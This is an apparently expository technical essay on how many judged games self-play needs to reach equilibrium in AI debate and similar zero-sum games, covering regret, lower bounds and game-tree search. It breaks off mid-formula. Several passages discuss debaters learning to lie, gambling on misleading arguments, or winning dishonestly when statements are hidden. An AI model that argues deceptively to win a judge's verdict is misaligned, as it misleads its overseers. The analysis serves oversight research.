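# How many judged games self-play needs to learn equilibrium in debate and other zero-sum games with hidden information

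## Debate as a game with a single verdict

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer unaided. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, and training rewards the side the judge picks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both agents see the question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent maximises only its own chance of winning, which lowers the other's, so the game is zero-sum.

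Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange leaves out the beaches and the February weather because it follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on every game that could follow it, but a novice can count the score of one game between strong players and treat the result as evidence about the opening.

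How much one debate proves therefore depends on how well the debaters play. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won for a bad reason. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium of debate, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. They also hoped that self-play, in which a system trains by playing against itself, would come close to such an equilibrium. They could cite Go, chess and Dota 2 in support of self-play, but no theorem, and OpenAI acknowledged in its public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that it had no theoretical guarantees about self-play. Irving and colleagues also described how self-play might fail. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because nobody is lying any more. One of them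 then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

A useful guarantee must state how many debates the two systems have to play, and the judge has to decide, before their strategies are close to equilibrium. Theorists call one complete play of the game an episode, and they call the number of episodes a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy its sample complexity. This number matters because verdicts take human time. Irving and colleagues expected that time to run short, and suggested training a model to predict the human's decisions and judge most of the debates.

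### The tree and the verdict

The extensive form represents a game of successive moves as a tree. Each node is a state of play, each branch is a possible move, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete play. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate in this form. Chance first draws a state of the world, which both debaters see along with the question. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, then alternate arguments until the dialogue ends. The judge makes one check on the facts, and the debaters receive payoffs that sum to zero. The judge's habits determine the scoring rule, and a judge who interrupts with questions is modeled as a chance player with a fixed strategy, so only the two debaters adapt.

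An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. If Bob picks his answer without hearing Alice's, the positions that follow from her possible answers form one information set for him, and he must choose with the same probabilities in all of them. Once the arguments begin, both debaters have heard everything, so every information set holds a single position and the game has perfect information. Some versions of debate hide more, and even in an open debate a model of limited capacity may behave as if it could not see everything, which is one reason Irving and colleagues refer to Nash equilibria and not simply to optimal play. Most of the theory needs a weaker condition called perfect recall, which means that each player remembers its own past moves and everything it has observed. A debater with the transcript in front of it meets that condition.

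The only payoff is the verdict, which gives Alice a number between 0 and 1 and Bob the remainder. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) scored debates this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Gemini model in both roles. They polled a frozen, weaker judge model eight times on each debate; if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. These payoffs sum to one instead of zero, which has no effect on the equilibria. They also penalized long or badly formatted text, but each penalty falls on one player alone, so only the verdict, not the whole reward, has a constant sum. Their basic protocol has two moves, each an entire text, in which Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique. A longer version adds a rebuttal by Alice.

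Debaters receive a payoff only when the debate ends. If Alice loses after making three statements, the payoff doesn't show which one lost her the debate. When the payoff is just a win or a loss, only the chance of winning counts, so a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, perhaps on a misleading argument. Irving and colleagues note the same effect in Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight. They suggest graded scores as a possible remedy, though these would demand more of the judge.

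### A debate small enough to solve by hand

Take a public debate of m statements, in which Alice speaks first, the two alternate, and each speaker has b options at every turn. With b = 2 and m = 4 there are sixteen complete debates. Call the options L and R, for two lines of argument. The judge's verdicts for Alice might be these:

| First two statements | Then L, L | Then L, R | Then R, L | Then R, R |
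|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice L, Bob L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice L, Bob R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice R, Bob L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice R, Bob R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone with the table can solve the game by working backward from the last statement. Bob speaks last and picks a 0 whenever he can. In the top row, Alice's second statement should be L, because she then wins whatever Bob says, whereas after R he can win by saying L. In the second row she should say R, for the same kind of reason. She always wins in the third row, and in the fourth Bob can win after either statement. So if Alice opens with R, Bob wins by replying R, but he has no winning reply to L. Alice therefore opens with L, and the value of the game, which is the payoff when both sides play their best, is 1.

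If both debaters choose at random, Alice wins six debates out of eight whether she opens with L or R, so a tally of those results can't distinguish the two openings. The difference appears only with good play further down the tree, and a learner has to learn to play well from the same verdicts.

Counts of the tree's size follow Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*. X and Y are the numbers of information sets of the two players, A and B are the numbers of actions at each, and H is the length of the game. Their model has both players act at every step, but it allows the number of actions to vary, so the debater whose turn it isn't has a single option and nothing to learn, and the count can leave those steps out. Before the k-th statement there are b^(k−1) possible transcripts, each with b continuations, which makes b^k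 pairs of position and statement. Adding these up over the whole debate gives

$$XA + YB = b + b^2 + \dots + b^m.$$

In the small tree, Alice has 5 information sets and Bob has 10, each with two options, so the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. In a debate of six statements with ten options each, Alice has 10,101 information sets and Bob has 101,010, so the sum is 1,111,110. The last statement accounts for 1,000,000 of that. Adding a statement multiplies the sum by about b, the number of options per statement. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of episodes a learner needs grows in proportion to the sum.

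### Why the expected verdict is linear

A strategy, or policy, gives a player's probabilities for each option at each of its information sets. A player could instead list every complete plan ("if she says this, I say that") and randomise over plans, but the list becomes too long to handle. Bob has 2^10 = 1,024 plans in the small tree and 10^101,010 in the larger one.

Move-by-move probabilities are compact, but they can make the expected payoff nonlinear in a player's own strategy. The chance that a particular debate occurs is the product of all the probabilities along its path, and several of those belong to the same player. In an example from von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, a payoff of 10 follows two moves by each player. It contributes 10·Y_a·X_R·Y_p·X_U to the expected payoff, where X_R and X_U are player 1's probabilities of the moves R and U, and Y_a and Y_p are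 player 2's probabilities of a and p. The expected payoff is not linear in player 1's strategy because player 1 chooses both X_R and X_U, which are multiplied together.

The solution is to treat each product as a single variable. With x_RU = X_R·X_U and y_ap = Y_a·Y_p, the term becomes 10·x_RU·y_ap. The sequence form does this for every action at every information set, storing the product of the player's own move probabilities up to and including that action. In an example from *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023), it stores 0.08 for a player who makes one move with probability 0.1 and a later one with probability 0.8. These stored weights cannot be negative, and the weights of the actions at an information set must add up to the weight of the player's own last move before it, or to 1 if the player has not moved yet. Dividing an action's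 weight by that total gives the probability of choosing that action there. This division requires perfect recall, because it makes sense only if a single sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set.

Now let μ stand for Alice's policy and ν for Bob's. For a complete debate z, let μ(z) be the product of Alice's move probabilities along it, ν(z) the product of Bob's, c(z) the product of any chance probabilities and u(z) the average verdict for Alice. The expected verdict is

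$$V(\mu,\nu)=\sum_{z}\mu(z)\,\nu(z)\,c(z)\,u(z).$$

If Bob's policy stays fixed, every term is one of Alice's stored numbers times a constant, so V is linear in her strategy. V is also linear in Bob's strategy when Alice's policy stays fixed. If the game's tree and payoffs are known, solving a linear program therefore finds an equilibrium, and the program's size grows in proportion to the tree's.

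### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. The exploitability gap of a pair of policies adds up what the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}V(\mu',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}V(\mu,\nu').$$

The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and a pair whose gap is at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. If both debaters in the small tree speak at random, Alice wins 12 of the 16 debates, so V = 0.75. A perfect Alice would always beat a random Bob. A perfect Bob would hold a random Alice to 0.25, because he would win half the time when she opens with L and every time when she opens with R. The gap is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, made up of the 0.25 Alice could gain by playing perfectly against a random Bob and the 0.5 Bob could gain by playing perfectly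 against a random Alice.

The small tree also has an equilibrium in which Bob plays terribly. Once Alice opens with L and follows up correctly, he loses whatever he does, so the definition of equilibrium does not constrain his play. He need not even know how to refute the opening R. If he has lost that skill, R wins for Alice as surely as L, and she has no reason to prefer L until Bob relearns the refutation. This is a small example of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, and a gap of zero does not rule out its first step. They also distinguished whether training can find approximately optimal play from whether approximately optimal debaters are honest. The exploitability gap is relevant to the first question. A small gap is evidence of honesty only if the judge rewards honesty.

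### What the learner gets to see

Someone who has the table of all sixteen verdicts has full feedback and doesn't need to play any games. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for that case, most of which go through the whole game tree at each step of the computation. The paper itself studies bandit feedback, where the learner sees only what happened in the game it played. After the debate L, L, R, R, for example, Alice knows that she won, but not that a different last statement from Bob would have beaten her, or that saying L at her second turn would have been safe. She also sees only Bob's statements, not the probabilities with which he chose them.

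Debate experiments have often used more information than one verdict per game. Irving and colleagues tested their proposal on images of handwritten digits. Two players took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that acted as judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit chosen in advance. With six pixels the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The players did not learn from earlier games. Instead, they searched the game tree anew, simulating 10,000 continuations per move. Each continuation ended in a call to the judge, so a six-move game took roughly 60,000 judgments, which a small classifier can supply but a human cannot. Kenton and colleagues get extra information with fewer judgments. They pick one turn at random, keep everything before it fixed, and sample several responses from there, so the learner can compare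 alternatives at the same position. Each response still needs its own verdict and should therefore be counted as an episode.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Alice cannot compute the exploitability gap from her own games, since it depends on debates that never took place. Most of the theory works through a different quantity, regret, which looks at one player at a time. After T episodes with policies μ¹, …, μ^T for Alice and ν¹, …, ν^T for Bob, her regret is the amount by which the best single strategy in hindsight would have beaten her actual record against the same sequence of opponents:

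$$R_A=\max_{\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V(\mu,\nu^t)-V(\mu^t,\nu^t)\right].$$

If she could expect 60 wins from 100 debates, and some fixed strategy could have expected 75 against the same hundred versions of Bob, her regret is 15. Bob's regret is the mirror image:

$$R_B=\max_{\nu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V(\mu^t,\nu^t)-V(\mu^t,\nu)\right].$$

When the two are added, the actual results V(μ^t, ν^t) cancel. What remains is the best Alice could have done against all of Bob's policies, minus the least that Bob could have conceded to all of hers. Because V is linear in each strategy, playing against Bob's T policies one after another gives the same total as playing T times against their average, which we can write ν̄, and likewise for Alice's average μ̄. So

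$$R_A+R_B=T\left[\max_{\mu}V(\mu,\bar\nu)-\min_{\nu}V(\bar\mu,\nu)\right]=T\cdot\mathrm{gap}(\bar\mu,\bar\nu).$$

The gap of the average policies is the sum of the two regrets divided by the number of episodes. Kozuno and colleagues call this result folklore and prove it in an appendix, and Bai and colleagues use it to derive their guarantees. If each debater keeps its own regret low, their average policies approach equilibrium, and neither needs to know how the other learns.

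The averaging has to happen in the sequence form, which weights each episode's policy by the probability that the player's own moves reach the position. Suppose that in one episode Alice always opens with L and, after Bob's L, always says L again. In a second episode she opens with L only a tenth of the time and, after Bob's L, would always say R. A simple average of her probabilities at that later position gives L a weight of one half. The correct weight is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, because Alice's own moves are ten times as likely to reach the position under the first policy. Kozuno and colleagues define the average policy with this weighting.

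The identity also converts a bound on regret into a number of games. If neither player's regret after T episodes exceeds c√T, for some constant c that depends on the size of the game tree, the gap is at most 2c/√T, and 4c²/ε² episodes are enough for an ε-equilibrium. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many debates.

These results apply to the average policies, and the policies that the debaters hold at any one moment can be much worse. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick H or T at the same time, and the judge favours Alice when the answers match and Bob otherwise. Over four episodes Alice plays H, H, T, T and Bob plays H, T, T, H. Each wins twice, and neither would have won more by giving the same answer every time, so both regrets are zero and the average policies, which pick H and T equally often, are an exact equilibrium. Yet in every episode the loser could have won by switching,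 and the pair of policies in use had an exploitability gap of 1, the largest possible.

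## The fewest games any learner can need

A better learning rule might always reach equilibrium with fewer games, and a lower bound limits how many fewer. It applies to every possible rule, including one that controls both debaters and plans their play jointly. Bai and colleagues prove that for any such rule, and any ε up to 1, there is a game on which the final strategies have an expected exploitability gap of at least ε unless the number of episodes T satisfies

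$$T \ge c\,\frac{XA+YB}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here c is a fixed constant, the same for all games.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, prove a lower bound for learners that must reach an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. If every information set offers a player the same number of actions, such a learner needs on the order of (XA + YB)·log(1/(4δ))/ε² episodes. Raising the required confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the logarithm only from 3.2 to 5.5. If the number of actions may vary between information sets, the bound is larger by a factor of H, the length of the game.

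### A bandit hidden in the tree

Both proofs start from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise gives 0. Suppose that this probability is 1/2 for every arm except one, for which it is 1/2 + ε.

After n pulls, an arm's observed win rate typically differs from its true rate by about 0.5/√n. With ε = 0.1, a hundred pulls reduce this error to 0.05, half the difference the learner needs to detect. It therefore takes about 1/ε² pulls to tell a good arm from an ordinary one. Any of the K arms could be the good one, so the whole search takes about K/ε² pulls.

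Fiegel and colleagues show why even a cleverer learner, one that gives up on bad arms early, can't avoid most of these games. They compare K + 1 bandits. In one, the level bandit, every arm gives a reward with probability 1/2. In each of the others, a different arm has a slightly higher probability, 1/2 + Δ. A learner can distinguish the level bandit from the one that favours arm k only by pulling arm k, and each pull changes the odds between the two by a factor of only 1 + 2Δ or 1 − 2Δ. When T pulls are spread over K arms in the level bandit, some arm gets at most T/K of them. If T/K is well below 1/Δ², the learner behaves almost the same way when that arm is the good one, and usually ends up favouring another.

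Bai and colleagues turn the bandit problem into a game tree. One player makes H choices in a row, with A options each time. The opponent has only one action at each step, so it can't affect the outcome. Nothing is hidden, and the game pays 0 or 1 only after the last choice. Each of the A^H possible sequences of choices then works like one arm of the bandit. The player has X = 1 + A + … + A^(H−1) information sets, so XA is at most twice A^H, and the A^H/ε² episodes the bandit needs become XA/ε² up to a constant. Swapping the players' roles gives a second game that needs YB/ε². A learner that succeeds on both games therefore needs at least on the order of (XA + YB)/ε² episodes.

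### Why one final verdict gives so little away

This hard game has the same payoff structure as debate. Suppose one speaker makes four choices, each between two options, L and R. The judge decides fifteen of the sixteen possible sequences by a fair coin flip. On the remaining sequence, say L, R, R, L, the speaker wins with probability 0.6. A speaker who says L, R, R, R has made three of the four correct choices but still wins half the time, the same as a speaker who got all four wrong.

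Testing every full sequence takes fewer games than settling the opening first by comparing the average result after L with the average after R. If the later choices are random, an opening L leads to the good sequence only one time in eight, so L wins 51.25% of the time and R wins 50%. Detecting that difference of 0.0125 takes about 1/0.0125² = 6,400 plays of each opening, while playing all sixteen sequences a hundred times each takes only 1,600 in total. The disadvantage of settling the opening first grows as the game gets longer, because the difference in win rate is ε/A^(H−1).

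The learner would need far fewer episodes if the judge also scored each statement as the speaker made it, with the right statement scoring a win 60% of the time and the others 50%. The learner could then find the right first statement, keep it fixed and go on to the next, which takes about AH/ε² episodes in total. With ten options for each of six statements, that is about 6,000 episodes instead of 100 million.

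### Whether debate pays the extra factor of H

Fiegel and colleagues get their extra factor from a game unlike a debate. The player chooses among K actions at the start, then has only one action available at each later step and receives the same reward H times. Each of the K branches contains H actions, so the game has KH actions in total. This total replaces XA when the number of actions varies.

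The total payoff in this game runs from 0 to H. Two actions whose totals differ by ε differ by ε/H at each step, and seeing the same reward H times gives no more information than seeing it once. Telling the actions apart therefore takes about H²/ε² plays of each, or KH²/ε² altogether. This equals H times the total number of actions, divided by ε².

Suppose instead that the same tree gives only one reward, a verdict between 0 and 1 at the end. The actions then differ by the full ε, and K/ε² plays are enough. That is H times fewer than the total number of actions divided by ε², so this game gives no reason to expect the extra factor of H in debate. For the case with a fixed number of actions, Fiegel and colleagues use a tree that gives rewards only at its leaves, much like Bai and colleagues' game, and the factor of H does not appear. This evidence suggests that the length of a debate raises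 the minimum only by making the tree bigger.

### What the formula gives for small debates

In a public debate XA + YB is b + b² + … + b^m, so the bound gives these numbers of debates, ignoring the constant c:

| Options b | Statements m | XA + YB | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 30 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 126 | 12,600 | 1.26 million |
| 10 | 4 | 11,110 | 1.1 million | 1.1 × 10^8 |
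| 10 | 6 | 1,111,110 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 8 | 111,111,110 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^12 |

Adding one statement per debater multiplies the number of debates needed by about b². At five minutes per verdict, one judge would need more than 4,000 working years to decide the 1.1 × 10^8 debates in the fourth row.

Playing sixteen debates would fill in the small tree's table of sixteen verdicts, because the table gives each debate a fixed verdict. The figure of 3,000 is higher because it includes the factor 1/ε², which comes from noise. With noise, the same transcript can win once and lose another time, because the judge wavers or because different people do the judging. Noise can also arise with a perfectly consistent judge. In one of Fiegel and colleagues' constructions, the rewards follow fixed rules but depend on random bits that the game draws at the start and the player never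 sees. Similarly, a verdict that depended on a fact unknown to both debaters would look random to them. Without noise, the factor 1/ε² disappears, but the larger tree still has a million different debates.

### Many questions

Suppose now that there are Q questions instead of one, that each debate begins with a question drawn uniformly at random, and that nothing learned about one question helps with another. Both debaters see the question, so each question has its own copy of the tree, and XA + YB becomes Q times as large.

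Bai and colleagues mention an alternative proof that fits this case. It uses a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees one of X situations and then chooses among A actions, and the minimum is again of order XA/ε². If the situations are Q questions, each comes up in about T/Q episodes, and the learner has to solve a separate bandit for each. It could neglect a few questions, but not most, because ε limits the average gap over all of them. A thousand questions would raise the small tree's 3,000 debates to 3 million.

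In practice, a training set may contain each question only once or twice. A learner that kept a separate table for each question would then learn almost nothing, however many debates it played. To make progress, a learner has to use what the questions have in common, but the hard games used to prove these bounds have no common structure.

### What a worst case leaves out

The theorems show that *some* game with a given XA + YB needs this many episodes. In that game, one sequence is slightly better than the rest, and playing the others gives no information about which one it is. Real arguments have more structure. A statement that persuades a judge in one debate will often persuade a judge in a similar one, and a language model is already somewhat more likely to try promising statements when training starts.

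The hard game also has only one speaker. If Alice and Bob alternate and the judge ignores everything Bob says, Alice's m/2 statements form a bandit with b^(m/2) arms. The proof then gives a minimum of only b^(m/2)/ε² debates. For six statements with ten options each, the minimum is 100,000 debates, about a thousandth of the figure in the table.

The need to find refutations can raise the minimum again. Suppose a debate has two statements, and every opening but one has a single weakness, a reply that lowers Alice's chance of winning by 2ε. To rule out an opening, the learner must find that reply among b possible replies, which takes about b/ε² debates. There are b openings, so the full search takes about b²/ε² debates, in proportion to the size of the whole tree. For longer debates with alternating speakers, the two theorems show only that the minimum lies between b^(m/2)/ε² and b^m/ε².

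### Easier games

Some bounds depend on the particular game as well as its size. Under the standard bound for bandits, the learner needs to pull each arm about min(1/ε², 1/Δ²) times, where Δ is how far the arm's average payoff falls below the best arm's. An arm that is worse by 0.3 takes about 11 pulls to discard, even if ε is 0.001.

Researchers have extended this idea to matrix games, in which both players make one choice at the same time and a table gives the average payoff for every pair of choices. In *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) determine how many samples a learner needs in the two-by-two case, up to logarithmic factors. They distinguish between finding strategies whose payoff against each other is within ε of the value of the game and finding an ε-equilibrium.

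The H-or-T game, which Alice wins when the two picks match, shows the difference between getting the payoff right and finding an equilibrium. If Alice plays H with probability 1/2 + x and Bob with probability 1/2 + y, Alice wins with probability 1/2 + 2xy. With x = y = 0.05, the payoff is off by only 0.005, because the two errors multiply. The exploitability gap is |x| + |y| = 0.1, because each player can exploit the other's error directly. Estimating the table from n samples per entry leaves errors of about 1/√n in both strategies, so about 1/ε samples are enough to get the payoff within ε, while an ε-equilibrium still takes on the order of 1/ε². Debate needs the equilibrium, because the payoff can be right even when a strategy is easy to exploit. If Alice always picks H and Bob mixes evenly, the payoff is exactly the value of the game, but Bob could win every time by always picking T.

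Larger savings are possible when the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player has one best choice and no need to randomise. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who run the same bandit algorithm and see only their own choices and payoffs. Each player's regret over T episodes is at most of order c₁ log T + √(c₂T), where c₁ grows as the gaps shrink and c₂ depends on how many actions the equilibria use. If the equilibrium is unique and pure, the bound reduces to c₁ log T. Since the gap of the average policies equals total regret divided by T, the number of episodes needed to reach a gap of ε then grows like 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

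Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, find the same division for a learner that controls both players. Each round, the learner draws a payoff table from its current beliefs, plays an equilibrium of that table and updates its beliefs on the result. In games with a unique equilibrium, the exploitability gaps of the strategies it plays add up to order √T over T rounds, or order log T if the equilibrium is pure. They also prove that no learner can do better than order √T in the worst case, even when the equilibrium is unique.

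In their analysis of the √T term, if the equilibrium mixes evenly over d actions, the number of rounds needed for a small average gap grows with d log d once the learner has had time to rule out the other actions, however many there are. So a debater with a thousand possible statements, three of them good, might eventually learn almost as if there were only three. It still has to find those three, and the algorithm begins by trying every pair of actions once.

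Two other recent results have faster rates for weaker goals. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, considers a player who sees the opponent's choices, as debaters do in an open debate. Over T games against any opponent, the player's total winnings fall short of T times the value of the game by at most log² T times a constant that depends on the game. When the player cannot see those choices, a shortfall of order √T is unavoidable. In self-play, however, one player's shortfall is the other's surplus, so the two cancel and do not measure exploitability. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, need only about 1/ε samples, apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the game, to estimate an equilibrium with bias at most ε. This limits the estimate's systematic error,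 but a single run can still miss by more. They point out that getting an ε-equilibrium with high probability would take several runs.

The logarithmic rates are hard to apply to an open debate, even though working backward through one always gives a pure equilibrium. Treating a debate as a matrix game means giving every complete plan its own row or column, and even the small tree has 32 plans for Alice and 1,024 for Bob. The equilibrium also isn't unique, because four of Alice's plans always win and Bob can play any of his against them. In one form of Ito and colleagues' general bound, c₂ is the number of plans that appear in some equilibrium, minus two. Here that is 4 + 1,024 − 2 = 1,026, so the bound gives a count of order 1,026/ε², compared with 30/ε² from the tree itself.

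## How the count depends on what each debater can see

The sum XA + YB counts the situations a debater can tell apart, so a rule about who sees what can change the sum without changing the possible transcripts. Such rules also change which questions a debate can settle. In a public debate, each side can work backward from the last statement, as in the small tree, and never needs to randomise. When statements are private or simultaneous, a debater may have to randomise to avoid being predictable.

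### What a public debate can decide

Complexity theorists measure a debate's power by which questions a judge can answer correctly when both sides play optimally and the judge's time is polynomial in the length of the question. Irving and colleagues prove that a public debate with polynomially many statements can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Such a debate can't decide any question outside PSPACE, by a 1981 theorem that Feigenbaum (1998) describes in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*.

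Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes are below 2^20, about a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and so on. After twenty rounds they are disputing a single number, which the judge can test.

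The theorem assumes that both debaters already play optimally, with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address how they learn to do so. Later protocols, such as doubly-efficient debate, limit the computation that the honest side needs. Bob's choices alone can lead to any of a million numbers, so a learner that treated every transcript separately would have at least a million cases to learn, even though the honest strategy is just to count correctly.

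Feigenbaum's survey shows that the class remains PSPACE under several rule changes. Coin flips can replace Bob's statements. The judge can also decide after reading only a constant number of bits, chosen at random from the transcript, if the debaters encode their statements suitably.

### Private and simultaneous statements

Now suppose the debaters send their statements privately to the judge, who decides what to pass on. Complexity theorists call this a refereed game. If both debaters have perfect recall and the judge only has to favour the right side with probability at least one half, optimal play decides exactly the class EXP, the questions a computer can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

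The number of rounds matters if the right side must win with a probability of at least two thirds. Feigenbaum reports that Feige and Kilian settled this case in 1997. They showed that the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of private questions and answers, and exactly those in EXP with polynomially many rounds. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved the upper limit of EXP, according to *RG*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes. The game tree is exponentially large, but the sequence form gives a linear program that grows only in proportion to the tree, so exponential time is enough to solve the game. According to the same entry, the class falls from EXP to PSPACE if the judge's coin flips are public.

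The accuracy required can matter even more than the number of rounds. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues) studies games in which each player moves once, simultaneously, and a small circuit computes the payoff. Computing the exact value of such a game is as hard as any problem in EXP. Approximating a solution is much easier, because a randomised algorithm with access to an NP solver can find nearly optimal strategies.

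In debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, reported in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had both debaters write their arguments at the same time because they worried that speaking first or last would give one side an advantage.

### Fewer situations, but a different game

Three versions of the running examples show how the count depends on what each debater can see. In the first, the debate is public and the debaters take turns. In the second, both speak at once in each round and then see what the other said. In the third, neither ever sees the other's statements. The possible transcripts and the judge's verdicts are the same in all three.

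| What each debater sees | XA + YB, 2 options, 4 statements | Alice's winning chance at equilibrium in the small tree | XA + YB, 10 options, 6 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier statement | 30 | 1 | 1,111,110 |
| Every earlier round | 20 | 1 | 202,020 |
| Only its own statements | 12 | 2/3 | 2,220 |

In the last row, a debater who makes three statements with ten options each has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 information sets, and so 1,110 pairs of information set and option. The general lower bound for ε = 0.1 therefore falls from about 110 million debates to 222,000, fewer than the number of possible transcripts. Alice can't see Bob's replies, so she only needs to know how a line of argument does against them on average, rather than against each one.

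Hiding the statements also changes who wins. In the small public tree, Alice wins by opening with L and then picking her second statement to suit Bob's reply. When she can't see the reply, any fixed pair of statements loses to one of Bob's pairs. Her best strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, among L then L, L then R, and R then R, which wins two debates in three. If Alice is defending the true answer, the honest side loses a third of the time.

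The loss can be much larger. Suppose a dishonest debater picks one of ten false arguments, each with a different refutation. If the debate is public, the honest debater hears the argument and always wins. If the honest debater has to choose a refutation without hearing the argument, XA + YB falls from 110 to 20, but the dishonest debater can pick an argument at random and win nine times out of ten.

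It also isn't clear how many fewer debates the hidden game needs. The earlier minimum of 100,000 debates for the larger example comes from a game in which the judge ignores one speaker, and that game is just as hard when statements are hidden. A larger minimum for public debates would have to come from the work of finding refutations, which researchers have studied as game-tree search.

### Public trees with exact verdicts

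Suppose first that the judge always gives the same verdict, a win or a loss, on the same transcript. A learner controls both sides and can get a verdict on any transcript. To prove that Alice wins, the learner must find one good statement for each of her turns and check every reply Bob could make. In the small tree, this takes four of the sixteen verdicts: two after L, L, L and two after L, R, R. In general it takes b^(m/2) verdicts, or 1,000 of the million in the larger tree. These verdicts also give an exact equilibrium, in which Bob can play anything because he loses regardless.

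It is hard to know which transcripts to check. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method in computer chess, stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it already has. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025) explains that every algorithm needs between b^(m/2) and b^m verdicts, and that alpha-beta can reach both extremes, coming close to the minimum when it examines the best moves first and having to look at everything when the order is unlucky. A language model that already tends to suggest the strongest replies first would therefore save a great deal of search.

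Trying the moves in random order protects against the worst ordering. For trees with two options per move, this takes about n^0.753 of the n verdicts in the worst case. According to Ali Khan and Neininger's *Probabilistic Analysis for Randomized Game Tree Evaluation*, Saks and Wigderson proved that no randomised algorithm does better. With ten options, Boige and colleagues' formula for the same kind of search implies that each additional statement multiplies the number of verdicts by about 6.1, so six statements would take about 53,000. For trees of any shape, *Randomized vs. deterministic decision tree complexity for read-once Boolean functions* (1991) proves a weaker lower bound of about n^0.51.

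These minimums also apply to learning an equilibrium, because once two debaters play close to equilibrium, a few more debates between them reveal the winner. With two options per statement, n^0.753 eventually exceeds the earlier minimum of n^0.5/ε². At ε = 0.1 this happens at about 26 statements, ignoring constants. Finding refutations in a long public debate therefore takes more verdicts than the one-speaker bandit analysis implies, even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same debate.

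Random trees can make the search look easier than this. If every transcript gets its verdict independently, then for a given rate of wins the same side almost always wins a deep tree, and simple methods need close to b^(m/2) verdicts. Boige and colleagues argue that real games differ because a strong position usually has many wins below it. They generate trees from the top down, so that the verdicts below a position depend on who is winning there. One parameter sets how hard these trees are for randomised search, from the easiest case to the hardest.

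### Public trees with noisy verdicts

With noise, the learner has to repeat debates, and it matters which ones it repeats. Choosing them is the statistical problem behind Monte Carlo tree search, the method in AlphaGo that chooses a move by simulating many continuations. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) studies a learner that picks a complete transcript and observes a win or a loss, where the probability of a win is unknown. The learner must find an opening within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

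Their algorithms keep an upper and a lower bound on Alice's chance of winning for every transcript and pass them up the tree. A position where Alice moves takes the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its continuations, and a position where Bob moves takes the lowest of each. The learner compares the leading opening with its strongest challenger and picks whichever is less certain. From there it follows the continuation that could be best for Alice at her turns and worst for her at Bob's, until it reaches a transcript. It stops when the challenger can't be better than the leader by more than ε.

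The number of debates is at most of order

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{n}{\delta}\right)\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{\max(\Delta_\ell,\Delta_*,\varepsilon)^2},$$

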